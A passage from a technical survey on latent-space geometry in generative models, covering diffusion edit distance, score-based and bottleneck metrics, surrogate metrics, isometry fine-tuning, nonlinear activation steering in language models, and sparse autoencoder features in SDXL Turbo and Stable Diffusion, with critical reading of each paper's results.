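If the sampler is random, the Fisher–Rao metric, which compares distributions of images, can replace the pullback metric. Starting noise is a poor choice of latent point for this metric too, because almost nothing of any image remains at full noise. Every starting noise therefore leads to nearly the same distribution, and all distances are close to zero.

Karczewski and colleagues instead combine a noisy state and its noise level into one latent point. The resulting space, which they call "spacetime", has one more dimension than the data. The noisy state is x = αx₀ + σε, where x₀ is the clean image and ε is Gaussian noise. Together, x and its noise level determine a distribution over the clean images that x could have come from.

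These distributions form an exponential family, which gives a simple estimate of the energy of a path with N points:

E ≈ ((N − 1)/2) Σ (ηₙ₊₁ − ηₙ)·(μₙ₊₁ − μₙ),

where

η = (αx/σ², −α²/(2σ²)) and μ = (E[x₀ | x], E[‖x₀‖² | x]).

The first part of μ is the network's prediction of the clean image, x̂. The second part is ‖x̂‖² + (σ²/α) tr(∂x̂/∂x), where Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace with one random vector. A single Jacobian–vector product gives both x̂ and the derivative needed for the trace, so the energy of the path can be evaluated with N products, without running the sampler.

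An example with known distributions shows why geodesics pass through noise. Let the data be single numbers with a standard Gaussian distribution, let α = 1, and connect x = −1 to x = 1, both at noise level σ = 0.1. A path that stays at a fixed noise level has length

2 / (σ√(1 + σ²)),

which is 19.9 at σ = 0.1 but only 1.4 at σ = 1. The geodesic rises to a noise level of about 1 and comes back down, for a total length of 7.5. Crossing is cheap at high noise because the two states could then have come from many of the same clean values.

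Karczewski and colleagues interpret the geodesic between two images as a sequence of edits that adds just enough noise to remove what is specific to the first image, then removes noise to introduce what is specific to the second. They call the geodesic's length the Diffusion Edit Distance.

The distance depends on the noise level at the endpoints and becomes infinite for noise-free images. In the Gaussian example, lowering σ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the distance from 7.5 to 14.0. The image experiments used endpoints with σ = 0.368, which is a lot of noise for codes with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

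#### Tests of the edit distance

The image model was EDM2, a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet. Each path had 16 points and took 200 optimisation steps, which required 3,200 Jacobian–vector products plus the backward passes. This took about 6 minutes per image pair on an A100 with the largest version of the model, and would take about a minute with the smallest.

Karczewski and colleagues compared the edit distance with two standard measures on 200 image pairs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes. The edit distance's correlation with LPIPS was about −7%, which is indistinguishable from zero with this many pairs. The noise at the endpoints may hide some of the texture that LPIPS responds to.

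The correlation with structural similarity (SSIM) was 53%. SSIM is higher for more similar images, so a useful distance should correlate negatively with it. The paper does not state whether the SSIM scale was reversed first. If it was not, structurally similar pairs tended to have larger edit distances.

They also compared geodesics with the paths that the deterministic sampler takes from noise to image, but not with straight or spherical paths between images. The geodesics and sampler paths looked almost the same, although each geodesic took about two hours to compute.

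The strongest result comes from a test on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose shape was described by two angles. The method had to find paths between two stable shapes that avoid high-energy ones. Across 1,000 paths, the highest energy on each path averaged 37.36 ± 0.60, close to the lowest possible value of 36.42. The best competing method averaged 42.54 ± 7.42 and needed 1.29 billion energy evaluations, compared with 32 million for the new method, including those for its training data. This is good evidence that the metric can find meaningful paths, but with only two angles, a grid can cover the whole space.

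### Metrics from inside the denoising network

Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, fix the noise level and pull the metric back from the score, s, the gradient that FLIPD uses to estimate dimension. The metric is again JᵀJ, now with J = ∇s. For data spread evenly along a straight line, the score changes only with movement away from the line, so the metric assigns zero length to steps along the line and a large length to steps away from it. The metric is meant to keep paths parallel to the set of realistic images in the same way.

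The energy of a path is

E = (1/(2Δu)) Σ ‖s(xᵢ₊₁) − s(xᵢ)‖²,

where Δu is the spacing between points. This needs only one evaluation of the score per point, and no explicit Jacobian. By the same reasoning as in the proof about samplers, geodesics are straight lines in score space wherever the score map is invertible. A straight line of scores does not correspond to a straight blend of images, so the paths can still be useful. But the metric is flat there, so its intrinsic curvature carries no information.

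The noise level has to be intermediate. When Saito and Matsubara used no noise, a second face appeared behind the first and merged with it. Near full noise, the metric assigns almost the same length to a step in any direction, so it is no longer informative. Saito and Matsubara chose a noise level 60% of the way from a clean image to full noise.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, use the bottleneck metric to repaint a photograph of a face in the style of a painting. Their method, Stylus, starts from a blend x of the content code c and the style code s, with 90% content. It then adjusts x to reduce

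E = 0.9‖f(x) − f(c)‖² + 0.1‖f(x) − f(s)‖²,

up to a constant factor, where f maps a code to the bottleneck activations. The ideal result would have activations 0.9f(c) + 0.1f(s), another straight blend, this time in bottleneck space. Stylus takes at most ten steps and adjusts a single point, so it does not compute a full geodesic. It makes the same kind of adjustment to the queries in the network's attention layers, which largely determine where things appear in the picture.

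The gradient of this energy is proportional to Jᵀr, where J is the Jacobian and r is the difference between the current and ideal activations. Li and colleagues consider J too computationally demanding, so they use power iteration to find its leading singular direction and keep only the part of the gradient along it. However, a single backward product gives Jᵀr exactly without building J, while the approximation needs more products and discards information. Using four directions instead of one increased the time per image from 9.7 to 25.8 seconds on an H800 processor and hardly changed the scores, but the comparison did not include the exact gradient.

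The paper is also inconsistent about what f is. The main text defines it as the bottleneck map, while an appendix describes it as the complete noise predictor. At a fixed noise level, the predicted noise is the score multiplied by a constant, so the appendix's definition would give essentially the same metric that Saito and Matsubara use.

### Distances from a robust vision network

The collapse proof does not cover GANs, so for them the main problem is choosing an output distance. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* measures distance using features from a ResNet-50 classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. It adds up the squared feature changes from five stages of the network, dividing each by the number of activations in that stage. The method compares the features of neighbouring images along the path, so it never builds the metric explicitly.

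PCG aims to explain an image classifier with counterfactuals, which are altered images that the classifier assigns to another class. It first finds a geodesic in StyleGAN's latent space from the original image to a real example of the target class. It then lets the endpoint move and pulls it towards the original, while ensuring that the classifier still assigns it to the target class.

The paper shows interpolations with four metrics. Straight latent lines and pixel distance produced ambiguous animals and distorted textures midway. Features from a standard ResNet-50 produced better images, but these still faded or changed abruptly. The robust features produced the smoothest examples.

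The paper compares PCG with four counterfactual methods that move a single latent code. VSGD follows the classifier's gradient with ordinary latent steps, and REVISE adds a penalty for pixel changes. RSGD scales its steps with a pullback metric from pixels, and RSGD-C uses one from the classifier's last layer. The table gives the distance from each original to its counterfactual for animal faces generated with StyleGAN2.

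| Method | Pixel distance | Standard features | Robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCG | 1.14 ± 0.10 | 0.53 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.02 |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 ± 0.17 | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 1.75 ± 0.06 |
| RSGD | 1.32 ± 0.09 | 0.70 ± 0.07 | 1.85 ± 0.05 |
| VSGD | 1.49 ± 0.15 | 1.60 ± 0.09 | 2.90 ± 0.08 |
| REVISE | 0.73 ± 0.18 | 1.08 ± 0.10 | 2.70 ± 0.05 |

PCG's lead is much larger than the spread only for robust features. For standard features, its range slightly overlaps RSGD-C's, and REVISE has the smallest pixel distance. The robust distances come from a different robust network, an Inception-V3, which makes the test more independent, but two networks trained for robustness may well share biases that favour PCG.

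The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the metric, because PCG starts with a real example of the target class, while the other methods start only from the original image. But the choice of example seems to have little effect on the final result. With 15 different examples per image, the cat-to-dog counterfactuals differed from each other only about a fifth as much as random dog images did.

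A path with ten points took 3.4 minutes per image at 512×512 pixels on an H100, compared with 1.6 minutes for VSGD and 5.7 for RSGD. A path with 25 points took 10.9 minutes, but paths hardly became smoother beyond ten points.

### Do curved paths beat simple ones?

The best simple path between two starting noises is usually an arc. At the midpoint of a straight line between two random starting noises, the vector is about 29% shorter than a typical starting noise. Spherical interpolation follows an arc that keeps the length roughly constant, and it takes almost no computation.

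Saito and Matsubara tested both simple paths in Stable Diffusion 2.1, along with two methods that adjust the noise by simple rules and two that compute geodesics with different metrics. The stronger geodesic method, GeodesicDiffusion, favours regions where noisy images are common. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images as groups; lower is better.

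| Image set and number of pairs | Straight | Spherical | GeodesicDiffusion | Score metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphBench animation, 24 | 84.2 | 62.8 | 28.7 | 27.4 |
| MorphBench metamorphosis, 66 | 118.9 | 49.0 | 38.1 | 36.0 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, 100 | 95.7 | 37.8 | 36.0 | 32.5 |
| Animal faces, 100 | 119.6 | 26.1 | 25.8 | 21.0 |

Switching from straight to spherical paths accounts for 84–95% of the total improvement on three of the sets and 38% on the animation set. The remaining improvement is hard to interpret because FID is unreliable with so few images and the paper gives no spread for the FID scores.

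The two geodesic methods in the table had another advantage: a text prompt tuned to each pair of images. The simple paths seem to have had no such tuning, because their reconstruction errors were higher even though these errors depend only on the endpoints.

Another experiment, on video, separates the two effects. The task was to predict the middle frame of three, and the table shows the LPIPS distance between the predicted and true frames.

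| Video set and number of clips | Spherical, untuned | Score metric, untuned | Spherical, tuned | Score metric, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVIS, 21 | 0.487 | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.318 |
| Human poses, 56 | 0.320 | 0.350 | 0.200 | 0.170 |
| RealEstate10K, 26 | 0.301 | 0.325 | 0.200 | 0.178 |

The paper's main video table compares the last column with the first, and about 80% of the improvement between them comes from the prompt. Without tuning, spherical paths had better LPIPS scores than geodesics on all three sets, although geodesics had slightly lower pixel errors. With tuning, geodesics reduced LPIPS by 10–15%. The paper reports that its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant, based on a test that counts how often each method wins, but it gives no standard deviations to compare with the size of the gain.

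Computing the geodesics took 393 seconds per pair on an RTX A6000, compared with 217 for GeodesicDiffusion. Spherical paths skip the 500 rounds of path optimisation.

Li and colleagues tested Stylus on 20 photographs with 40 style images from each of two art collections, mainly comparing it with ten other methods for restyling or editing images. On the MetFace collection, Stylus had the lowest LPIPS distance from the original photographs (0.312, against 0.410 for the best of the ten) and the lowest identity loss (0.142, against 0.160). Ten people rated results for 30 image pairs and gave Stylus an average overall score of 4.35 ± 0.26 out of 5, against 3.96 ± 0.33 for the best of three other methods.

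None of these competing methods is a straight blend without the geometric refinement. An ablation removed the blending stage entirely, which raised LPIPS to 0.365 but improved identity loss to 0.125. This tests whether blending helps, but not how much the refinement adds to it.

Simple paths arguably suffice for most purposes. Shao et al. and Lobashev et al. both found that geodesics in image models are only slightly shorter than straight lines. The score metric improves on spherical paths when both use tuned prompts, but the gain is modest and takes several minutes of computation.

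But averages can hide abrupt boundaries. Ten steps that each change the image by 0.1 have the same total length as one jump of 1 and nine steps with no change. Saito and Matsubara also measured how much the step sizes varied, which is more sensitive to jumps. Spherical paths had more even steps than their geodesics on three of the four image sets. On the metamorphosis set, for example, the variation was 0.055 for spherical paths and 0.073 for geodesics. So the available evidence does not show that geodesics handle boundaries better.

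No path between two images on opposite sides of the boundary can avoid crossing it. A metric can still help locate the crossing, because the stretch factor along the path rises sharply there. Measuring this factor takes one Jacobian–vector product per point, and a straight or spherical path works just as well as a geodesic.

### What interpolation shows about interpretability

A realistic interpolation path shows that the metric assigns greater length to paths through unrealistic images, but not which properties the model represents or how it produces them. PCG uses a robust classifier to measure how large a change is, so a smooth path partly reflects that classifier's features.

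Wrong paths can also score well. When Saito and Matsubara lowered the noise level, their interpolation scores tended to improve while the interpolated pictures looked worse, because the method was blending the images patch by patch.

Changing how the model samples tests more directly whether its local geometry matters. Saito and Matsubara modified guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence but can make images less realistic. They used the score metric to reduce the part of the guidance that points in directions where the metric is large. Across 30,000 images at a typical guidance strength, FID fell from 14.29 to 13.81, and images matched their prompts equally well. At a higher strength, FID fell from 17.28 to 16.04. This supports the idea that directions where the metric is large lead away from realistic images, although the correction roughly triples the computation needed for sampling.

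Testing interpretability requires images with known properties, such as those in 3D-Shapes, where two images can differ only in the size of the object. If a metric reflects the properties a model has learned, the shortest path between two such images should change the size gradually without changing the colours, shape or orientation.

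## Learned approximations and training for simpler geometry

A geodesic solver has to run the generator at every point of a path in every round of optimisation, then start over for the next pair of images. Researchers have tried to avoid this repetition in two ways. Some replace the exact metric with a surrogate, an easily computed formula or small network that they fit once and query many times. Others train the generator so that its latent space has a simpler geometry and needs less measurement.

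### Three surrogate metrics

Kühnel and colleagues trained a second network to predict the metric at any latent code. *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric* (Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf, 2021) builds a metric from how densely codes fill each part of the latent space. PBCentroids, a method from *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, uses exact metrics at selected codes and interpolates between them.

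| Surrogate | Computed once | Computed at each code | Speed-up | Latent dimensions tested | Comparison with the exact metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted matrix | Exact metrics for training, then a small network | One pass through the small network | One geodesic: 30 seconds to 30 milliseconds | 2 | None |
| Density of codes | A density, learned along with the VAE | The density and its gradient | One statistical fit: 2 hours to 10 minutes | 2, 3, 5 and 10 | Shapes of paths, in two dimensions |
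| PBCentroids | Exact metrics at the centres | A weighted sum of matrices | Unknown, because exact geodesics did not fit in memory | 64 | None |

### Predicting the whole matrix

The geodesic equation uses the inverse of the metric, and inverting a slightly wrong matrix can magnify the error. Kühnel and colleagues therefore trained their network to predict both matrices. If M is the exact metric, M̂ the predicted metric and N̂ the predicted inverse, the network minimises

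‖M − M̂‖²/‖M‖² + ‖M⁻¹ − N̂‖²/‖M⁻¹‖² + ‖N̂M̂ − I‖²,

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries of a matrix. Suppose that M has 100 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and that the network predicts 0.001 instead of 0.01. The error is less than 0.01% of the size of M, but inverting the prediction gives 1,000 where the correct value is 100. The last term of the loss catches the mistake. If N̂ is correct, N̂M̂ has an entry of 0.1 where the identity matrix has 1, which adds 0.81 to the loss.

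The method needs no encoder, so it can also be used with GANs. But the experiment on handwritten digits used only two latent coordinates, so a table of exact metrics on a fine grid could have replaced the network. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a network can predict the metric in latent spaces with too many dimensions for such a grid.

Large latent spaces also make the network very large. At d = 16,384, an output layer fed by 256 hidden units would need 34 billion weights for each of the two matrices, more than the main models of FLUX.2 have in total. Each training example would also require 16,384 forward products. A matrix-free method can multiply a vector by the exact metric with only one forward and one backward product.

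Predicting a few properties of the matrix is more practical than predicting the full matrix. The network that Humayun and colleagues trained for Stable Diffusion's decoder outputs only the local scaling, a single number. Predicting fifty leading directions would take 819,200 numbers, still far fewer than the full matrix.

### A metric from the density of codes

The density-based metric also needs only one number per code. It is

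M(z) = m(z) I, with m(z) = (αν(z) + β)^(−2/d),

where ν is the density of latent codes and the positive constants α and β keep m within bounds. To learn ν, Arvanitidis and colleagues multiplied the VAE's usual Gaussian density by exp(f(z)), where f is a small network, and rescaled the result so that the total probability is 1. They trained f together with the VAE.

Distances are short where codes are dense, so geodesics tend to stay near the data. The geodesic equation becomes

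γ″ = (‖γ′‖²∇m − 2(∇m·γ′)γ′) / (2m),

which a solver can evaluate without running the decoder.

For the speed tests, the researchers used PCA to reduce each image of the digits 0, 1 and 2 to 100 numbers, then trained VAEs on the results. The solver failed in more than 25% of cases with the exact metric, while the density-based equation was stable and easier to solve. The researchers attribute the failures mainly to the metric's uncertainty term, which comes from *Latent Space Oddity* and relies on kernels. Some of the advantage therefore comes from dropping the kernels rather than from avoiding the decoder.

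They also compared the paths from both metrics on noisy samples of a wavy surface. The paths were mostly similar, including when the surface had a hole, which both sets of paths avoided. Adding a ball of extra points in the middle had opposite effects on the two metrics. The points raised the density, which shortened distances under the surrogate, but they also raised the decoder's uncertainty, which lengthened distances under the exact metric.

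A proof in the paper shows that the two metrics agree where the density and uncertainty are nearly constant and the decoder has little curvature. Both kinds of geodesic are almost straight under those conditions, so the proof covers only the case where a surrogate is least useful.

The metric stretches every direction at a given latent code equally, so it cannot show which directions change the image most. This is its biggest weakness for interpretation, though it can help find paths through populated regions.

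The approach also makes little sense for the starting noise of a diffusion model. That noise has the same Gaussian distribution whatever the model has learned, so the formula would give every model of the same latent dimension the same metric. Gaussian density is highest at the origin, while typical starting noise for Stable Diffusion 1.5 lies about 128 units from it. The shortest path between two starting noises would therefore pass even closer to the origin than a straight line does.

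### Interpolating between exact metrics

PBCentroids keeps the differences between directions. It selects representative codes z₁, z₂, … as centres, computes the exact metric M(zₖ) at each one, and combines their inverses:

M(z)⁻¹ = Σ exp(−‖z − zₖ‖²/(2τₖ²)) M(zₖ)⁻¹ + λI.

The width τₖ controls how far each centre's influence extends. Far from every centre, only λI remains in the inverse metric. The experiments used λ = 0.001, so the metric there is 1,000 times the identity matrix, which discourages paths from leaving the data.

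The experiments used wide kernels, with τₖ² about five times the average squared distance between a centre and the codes assigned to it. A centre at that typical distance from a code gets a weight of e^(−0.1), or 0.90, and a centre twice as far away gets 0.67. Kernels this wide can blur large differences in the metric. For example, if a one-dimensional latent space has two centres with exact metrics of 4 and 1, and each has a weight of 0.67 at the other, the formula gives about 1.09 and 0.86 at those centres, so a fourfold difference shrinks to 27%.

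Narrower kernels do not solve the problem in high dimensions, where all the centres are almost equally far from a given code. The squared distance between two random Gaussian codes averages 2d with a standard deviation of √(8d), which is 32,768 ± 362 at d = 16,384. If the kernel width τ is large, the centres get nearly equal weights and the metric hardly changes from code to code. A τ small enough for a difference of 362 to change a weight by a factor of 2.7 makes a typical weight about 10⁻³⁹, so the constant term λI outweighs the whole sum. Storing the metrics of 100 centres would also take more than 100 GB.

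The paper tested PBCentroids by interpolating between pairs of images that differed in one measurable quantity. The quantity was the area of a dark ellipse representing a tumour in synthetic head scans, and leaf area in photographs of plants. A rank correlation of 1 means that the quantity rose steadily along the path. On the scans, PBCentroids scored 0.96, compared with 0.94 for straight lines, and its images were closer to the real data. On the plants, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.98 for straight lines, and its images were further from the real data.

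These tests show whether the paths are useful, not whether the surrogate matches the exact metric. Checking the match directly would be easy at d = 64, because computing the exact metric at one extra code by two-sided finite differences takes only 128 decoder passes.

The paper mainly proposes a metric that makes steps in one direction, such as tumour growth, shorter than steps back. The researchers used it to extend a sequence from a single scan. With PBCentroids as the base metric and the same listed settings, the rank correlation was 0.59 in one table and 0.95 in another. A similar kernel method scored 1.00 in the first table and 0.48 in the second, while ordinary latent distance scored 1.00 in both. Separate training runs might explain these differences, but the results would then depend heavily on the run.

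### A decoder metric for language-model activations

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a decoder metric to language models to study activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it generates text. The usual method adds the same vector to every activation. This works best if the activations for a behaviour lie in a roughly flat space, so they first tried to measure how curved that space is.

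One study trained several VAEs to compress activations from one layer of a language model into far fewer latent coordinates. It averaged the decoders' metrics and computed geodesics between 500 random pairs of codes for each of four behaviours. The dimension reduction keeps the metric small, but the result describes the VAEs' approximation of the activations, not the language model's map from activations to text.

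Raval and colleagues divided each geodesic's length by the straight-line distance between the two latent codes. They found many ratios well above 1 and concluded that the activation space is not flat. However, the geodesic length is in activation units and the straight-line distance is in latent units, so the ratio also depends on the decoder's scale. For example, the linear decoder g(z) = 3z has no curvature but gives a ratio of 3 for every pair. Dividing by the distance between the decoded activations would remove this problem.

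The steering method uses kernel PCA rather than the learned metric. Kernel PCA here finds the main directions of variation among products of two or three activation coordinates. The method reduces each activation to 20 components, shifts them towards the desired behaviour and converts the result back to an activation. It then adds back the part of the original activation that the 20 components did not capture. A straight shift in the 20 components becomes a curved path through activation space, so the direction and size of the change depend on the starting activation.

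The researchers compared this with adding a fixed vector in two small language models. For the behaviours, the table gives the largest increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer, in percentage points. For the writing styles, it gives the increase in another model's rating out of 100.

| Target | Phi-3.5-mini, fixed vector | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Llama-3.2-1B, fixed vector | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball |
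|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Seeking power | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Seeking wealth | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |

Curveball did better in seven of the eight behaviour tests but only three of the eight style tests. This is good evidence that nonlinear steering can help with multiple-choice behaviours, but the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The results also provide little evidence about the decoder metric, which could be tested directly by steering along its geodesics.

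### Training for an even metric

The isometry loss of Hahm and colleagues changes the diffusion model instead of approximating its metric. It trains the model toward a scaled isometry, a map that multiplies all distances by the same constant, between the noisy image and the U-Net's bottleneck activations. If training fully achieved this, equal steps in any latent direction would change the bottleneck activations by the same amount, and the shortest latent paths would also be shortest in the bottleneck.

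The choice of the bottleneck matters because if the whole sampler were an isometry under pixel distance, straight lines in latent space would decode to linear blends of two images, the double-exposure problem that Karczewski and colleagues identified.

Let G be the metric of the sphere on which the starting noise approximately lies, and let R = JᵀJG⁻¹, where J is the Jacobian from noisy image to bottleneck. The loss is

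E[tr(R²)] / (E[tr(R)])²,

where E averages over noisy images. If R has eigenvalues 5 and 1 everywhere, the loss is (25 + 1)/6² = 0.72. If both are 3, it is 18/36 = 0.5, the minimum for two dimensions, and multiplying both by a constant changes nothing. The loss also penalises variation between codes. If both eigenvalues are 1 at half of the codes and 3 at the other half, the loss is 10/16 = 0.625.

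Both traces can be estimated with random vectors. For a face model with 256×256 images, computing one full Jacobian took 203 seconds on an A100, while one Jacobian–vector product took 0.6 seconds. The loss requires three of these products.

In this model, a true isometry between the noisy image and the bottleneck is impossible because the noisy image has six times as many dimensions. At least five-sixths of the latent directions therefore have no first-order effect on the bottleneck, and training can only make the effects of the remaining directions more uniform.

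#### Interpolation and image quality

Hahm and colleagues mostly fine-tuned existing models, adding the isometry loss with a small weight in the noisier half of the denoising steps. They measured smoothness with perceptual path length, which is based on the LPIPS distance between images a small step apart on a spherical path. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

| Model | Path length before | Path length after | FID before | FID after |
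|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 126 | 101 | 10.19 | 10.50 |
| Churches | 2,028 | 1,559 | 10.56 | 12.10 |
| Bedrooms | 4,515 | 3,809 | 11.95 | 12.02 |
| Faces, pixel diffusion | 648 | 455 | 15.89 | 16.18 |
| Faces, latent diffusion | 439 | 397 | 10.79 | 11.46 |

Path length fell by 10–30%, but image quality became slightly worse in every model. In one example, the original spherical path between two men passed through a woman's face, and the path in the fine-tuned model did not.

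Path length can also fall because a model produces less varied images, so a drop is only weak evidence of simpler geometry. Two other results are harder to explain by reduced variety. In the pixel-based face model, a linear classifier separated facial attributes more cleanly in the latent space. In another face model, converting photographs to starting noise and back gave a 30% lower squared error.

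The geometry became more even but stayed far from isometric. In the pixel-based face model, the average ratio between the largest and smallest stretch factors fell from 497 to 180, while an isometry has a ratio of 1. The length of spherical paths in the noise, measured in the bottleneck, fell from 2.67 to 2.50 times the direct distance between their ends. A researcher would still have to measure which directions are strong.

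Treating the starting noise as a flat space made the method much less effective, with a path length of 619 instead of 455. Increasing the penalty tenfold in the flat version reduced path length to 441 but raised FID to 30.28. A heavier penalty alone therefore does not produce an isometry without damaging the images.

#### Later work

*Contrastive Diffusion Alignment* (2025) reuses the isometric model on a dataset of facial expressions and reports strong interpolation in the model's latent space. The paper then learns a second, more structured space on top of that one.

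*Beyond Unimodal Bases* (2026) trains a normalizing flow, an invertible network that maps data to latent codes, with two geometric penalties. One discourages uneven stretching. The other, used for handwritten digits and rendered views of a blue whale, discourages abrupt changes in the metric between neighbouring codes. A slowly changing metric is easier to estimate from a few samples. The method still optimises a separate geodesic for each pair of endpoints, with 16 segments for the digits and 80 for a synthetic dataset.

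### Whether findings carry over to the original model

One objection to this training is that it produces a different model from the one people use. Hahm and colleagues argue that their method moves computation from inference to training, which happens only once, however many times people use the model. They also found that the loss barely changed how well the model learned to denoise, and that edits in the bottleneck still worked.

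The argument about compute is convincing for someone who wants smoother editing or interpolation, because they can use the fine-tuned model, but it does not help someone who wants to know why an existing model makes a particular mistake.

The theorem of Syrota and colleagues does not guarantee that distances in the fine-tuned model also hold in the original. It shows that decoders producing the same surface of outputs can give the same geodesic distances, so the distances would carry over if fine-tuning only rearranged the codes. But if that surface has intrinsic curvature, no rearrangement can make it flat, so a large enough penalty has to change the outputs. The isometry loss also measures distance between bottleneck activations, which fine-tuning changes too.

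Researchers could test the connection by finding directions in the fine-tuned model and applying them to the same starting noises in the original model. If both models change the image in the same way, the directions carry over. The test takes only a few generations per direction.

The training must also be repeated for every new model. Hahm and colleagues needed fewer than 5,000 training iterations on four A100s, but their largest images were 256×256 pixels and none of their models took text prompts. They expect the method to work for Stable Diffusion but left that to future research.

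## Sparse feature dictionaries for image generators

Sparse autoencoders leave the generator unchanged, whereas fine-tuning it for simpler geometry alters the model that researchers set out to explain. Researchers record the generator's internal activations while it produces many images, then train the autoencoder, a small separate network, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They look for features that recur across images, such as a tiger texture or rows of spectator seats, rather than trying to map the latent space. They test these features by switching them on and off.

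### From activations to features

At one layer of a generator, each position in the picture has an activation vector a with w numbers. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns it into m feature activations:

z = TopK(W(a − b) + c).

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies each active feature's vector by its activation and adds up the results:

â = b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₘfₘ.

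Training adjusts W, b, c and the feature vectors fᵢ to minimise the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖². Some versions have no fixed k and instead minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|),

where a larger λ pushes more of the feature activations towards zero. *CASL* (2026) uses this loss on a diffusion model's U-Net.

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input, a sparse autoencoder produces a code several times longer than its input. The longer code is motivated by the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more concepts than it has coordinates by giving them overlapping directions. The overlap causes little confusion if only a few concepts are present at once. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a bound showing that 1,280 dimensions can hold at least 1.8 million directions, no two with a dot product above 0.3.

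Here is an example with two coordinates and three features: "red" with the vector (1, 0), "dress" with (0, 1), and "red dress" with (0.6, 0.8). In this example, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation a with each feature, and b and c are zero. For a = (1.5, 2.1), the dot products are 1.5, 2.1 and 2.58. If k = 1, only "red dress" stays active, and the reconstruction is 2.58 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.548, 2.064). The squared error is 0.0036, compared with a squared length of 6.66 for a. Without "red dress", the encoder would keep "dress" and miss 34% of the squared length.

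### What the cost depends on

A sparse autoencoder has about 2wm weights, regardless of the latent dimension, and the method uses no grid. A larger image supplies more training vectors because it has more positions, but the dictionary can stay the same size.

Surkov and colleagues trained on layers with w = 1,280 and m = 5,120, which gives 13 million weights per layer. The training data are far larger. Each of the 1.5 million images supplied 256 vectors per layer, so the 384 million vectors for each layer would take up 983 GB at 16 bits per number. Because their model generates an image in one step, producing the data took about 1.5 million passes through the network. Lobashev and colleagues needed about four times as many passes to sample a single plane of starting noise.

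If the number of dictionary features m is a fixed multiple of the layer width w, the number of weights grows with the square of w. A dictionary for a layer of FLUX.1-schnell with w = 3,072 and m = 12,288 has 75 million weights. By comparison, the model's pullback metric at one latent code has 4.3 billion entries, even for a 512×512 image. However, each dictionary describes only one layer, and some researchers also train a separate one for each denoising step.

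### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo is a text-to-image model that needs only one to four steps. Its U-Net has 11 transformer blocks that bring in information from the prompt. Surkov and colleagues disabled each block in turn and chose the four with the largest effect on the image. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the change each of these four blocks makes to its input, using captions from a public dataset as prompts.

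The table shows how well the dictionaries reconstructed these changes with ten active features. The LPIPS column shows how much the image changes when the reconstruction replaces the block's real output. Specificity is the average CLIP similarity between images that strongly activate the same feature or neuron.

| Block | Explained variance, 640 features | Explained variance, 5,120 features | LPIPS change, 5,120 features | Specificity, features | Specificity, neurons |
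|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition (down.2.1) | 62.8% | 73.7% | 0.258 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Bottleneck (mid.0) | 51.5% | 58.8% | 0.163 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Detail (up.0.0) | 52.5% | 64.2% | 0.162 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Style (up.0.1) | 58.7% | 67.1% | 0.145 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Similarity is 0.57 for random images and 0.89 for images from the same prompt. The features are therefore more consistent than neurons, though only slightly in the bottleneck. The composition block has the highest explained variance, but its reconstruction changes the image most, so explained variance is a poor guide to how much of a block's effect a dictionary captures.

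To test whether the features cause what they seem to represent, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise and slightly different prompts, such as one with a bunny and one with a pig. They then added the features that were more active in the pig to the bunny's generation and subtracted some of the bunny's own features. A good edit raises the image's CLIP similarity to the new prompt while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original image small.

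This test used 296 pairs covering nine kinds of edit, with 160 active features per position. The first baseline transferred neurons, and the second copied the whole activation from one object to the other. At a given LPIPS distance, the features gave a higher CLIP similarity than both baselines for every kind of edit except object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

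Copying the whole activation was also highly effective, and transferring more features brought the results closer to those of a full copy. The main advantage of features is therefore finer control over how much to transfer. The researchers had checked by hand that each pair showed the intended difference and that the object masks were correct, so the results may be worse on unfiltered images.

Edits to colour, material, background and style relied mostly on the style block, and other edits on the detail block. The bottleneck had little effect, although earlier work on other diffusion models had found useful editing directions there.

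The dictionaries also worked without retraining in SDXL Turbo's four-step mode and in the original SDXL model, which uses many steps. If this holds more widely, researchers can train dictionaries on one-step generations, which take less compute, and use them to study the slower model.

### How features change during denoising

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps. They used 200,000 prompts to train separate dictionaries for three blocks at the first, middle and final steps, and extracted thousands of features.

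To label the features, they generated images from another 40,000 prompts and ran image-recognition networks that outline and name each object. A feature received an object's name if the intersection over union (IoU) of the feature's active area and the object's outlined area met a threshold of 0.5. IoU is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

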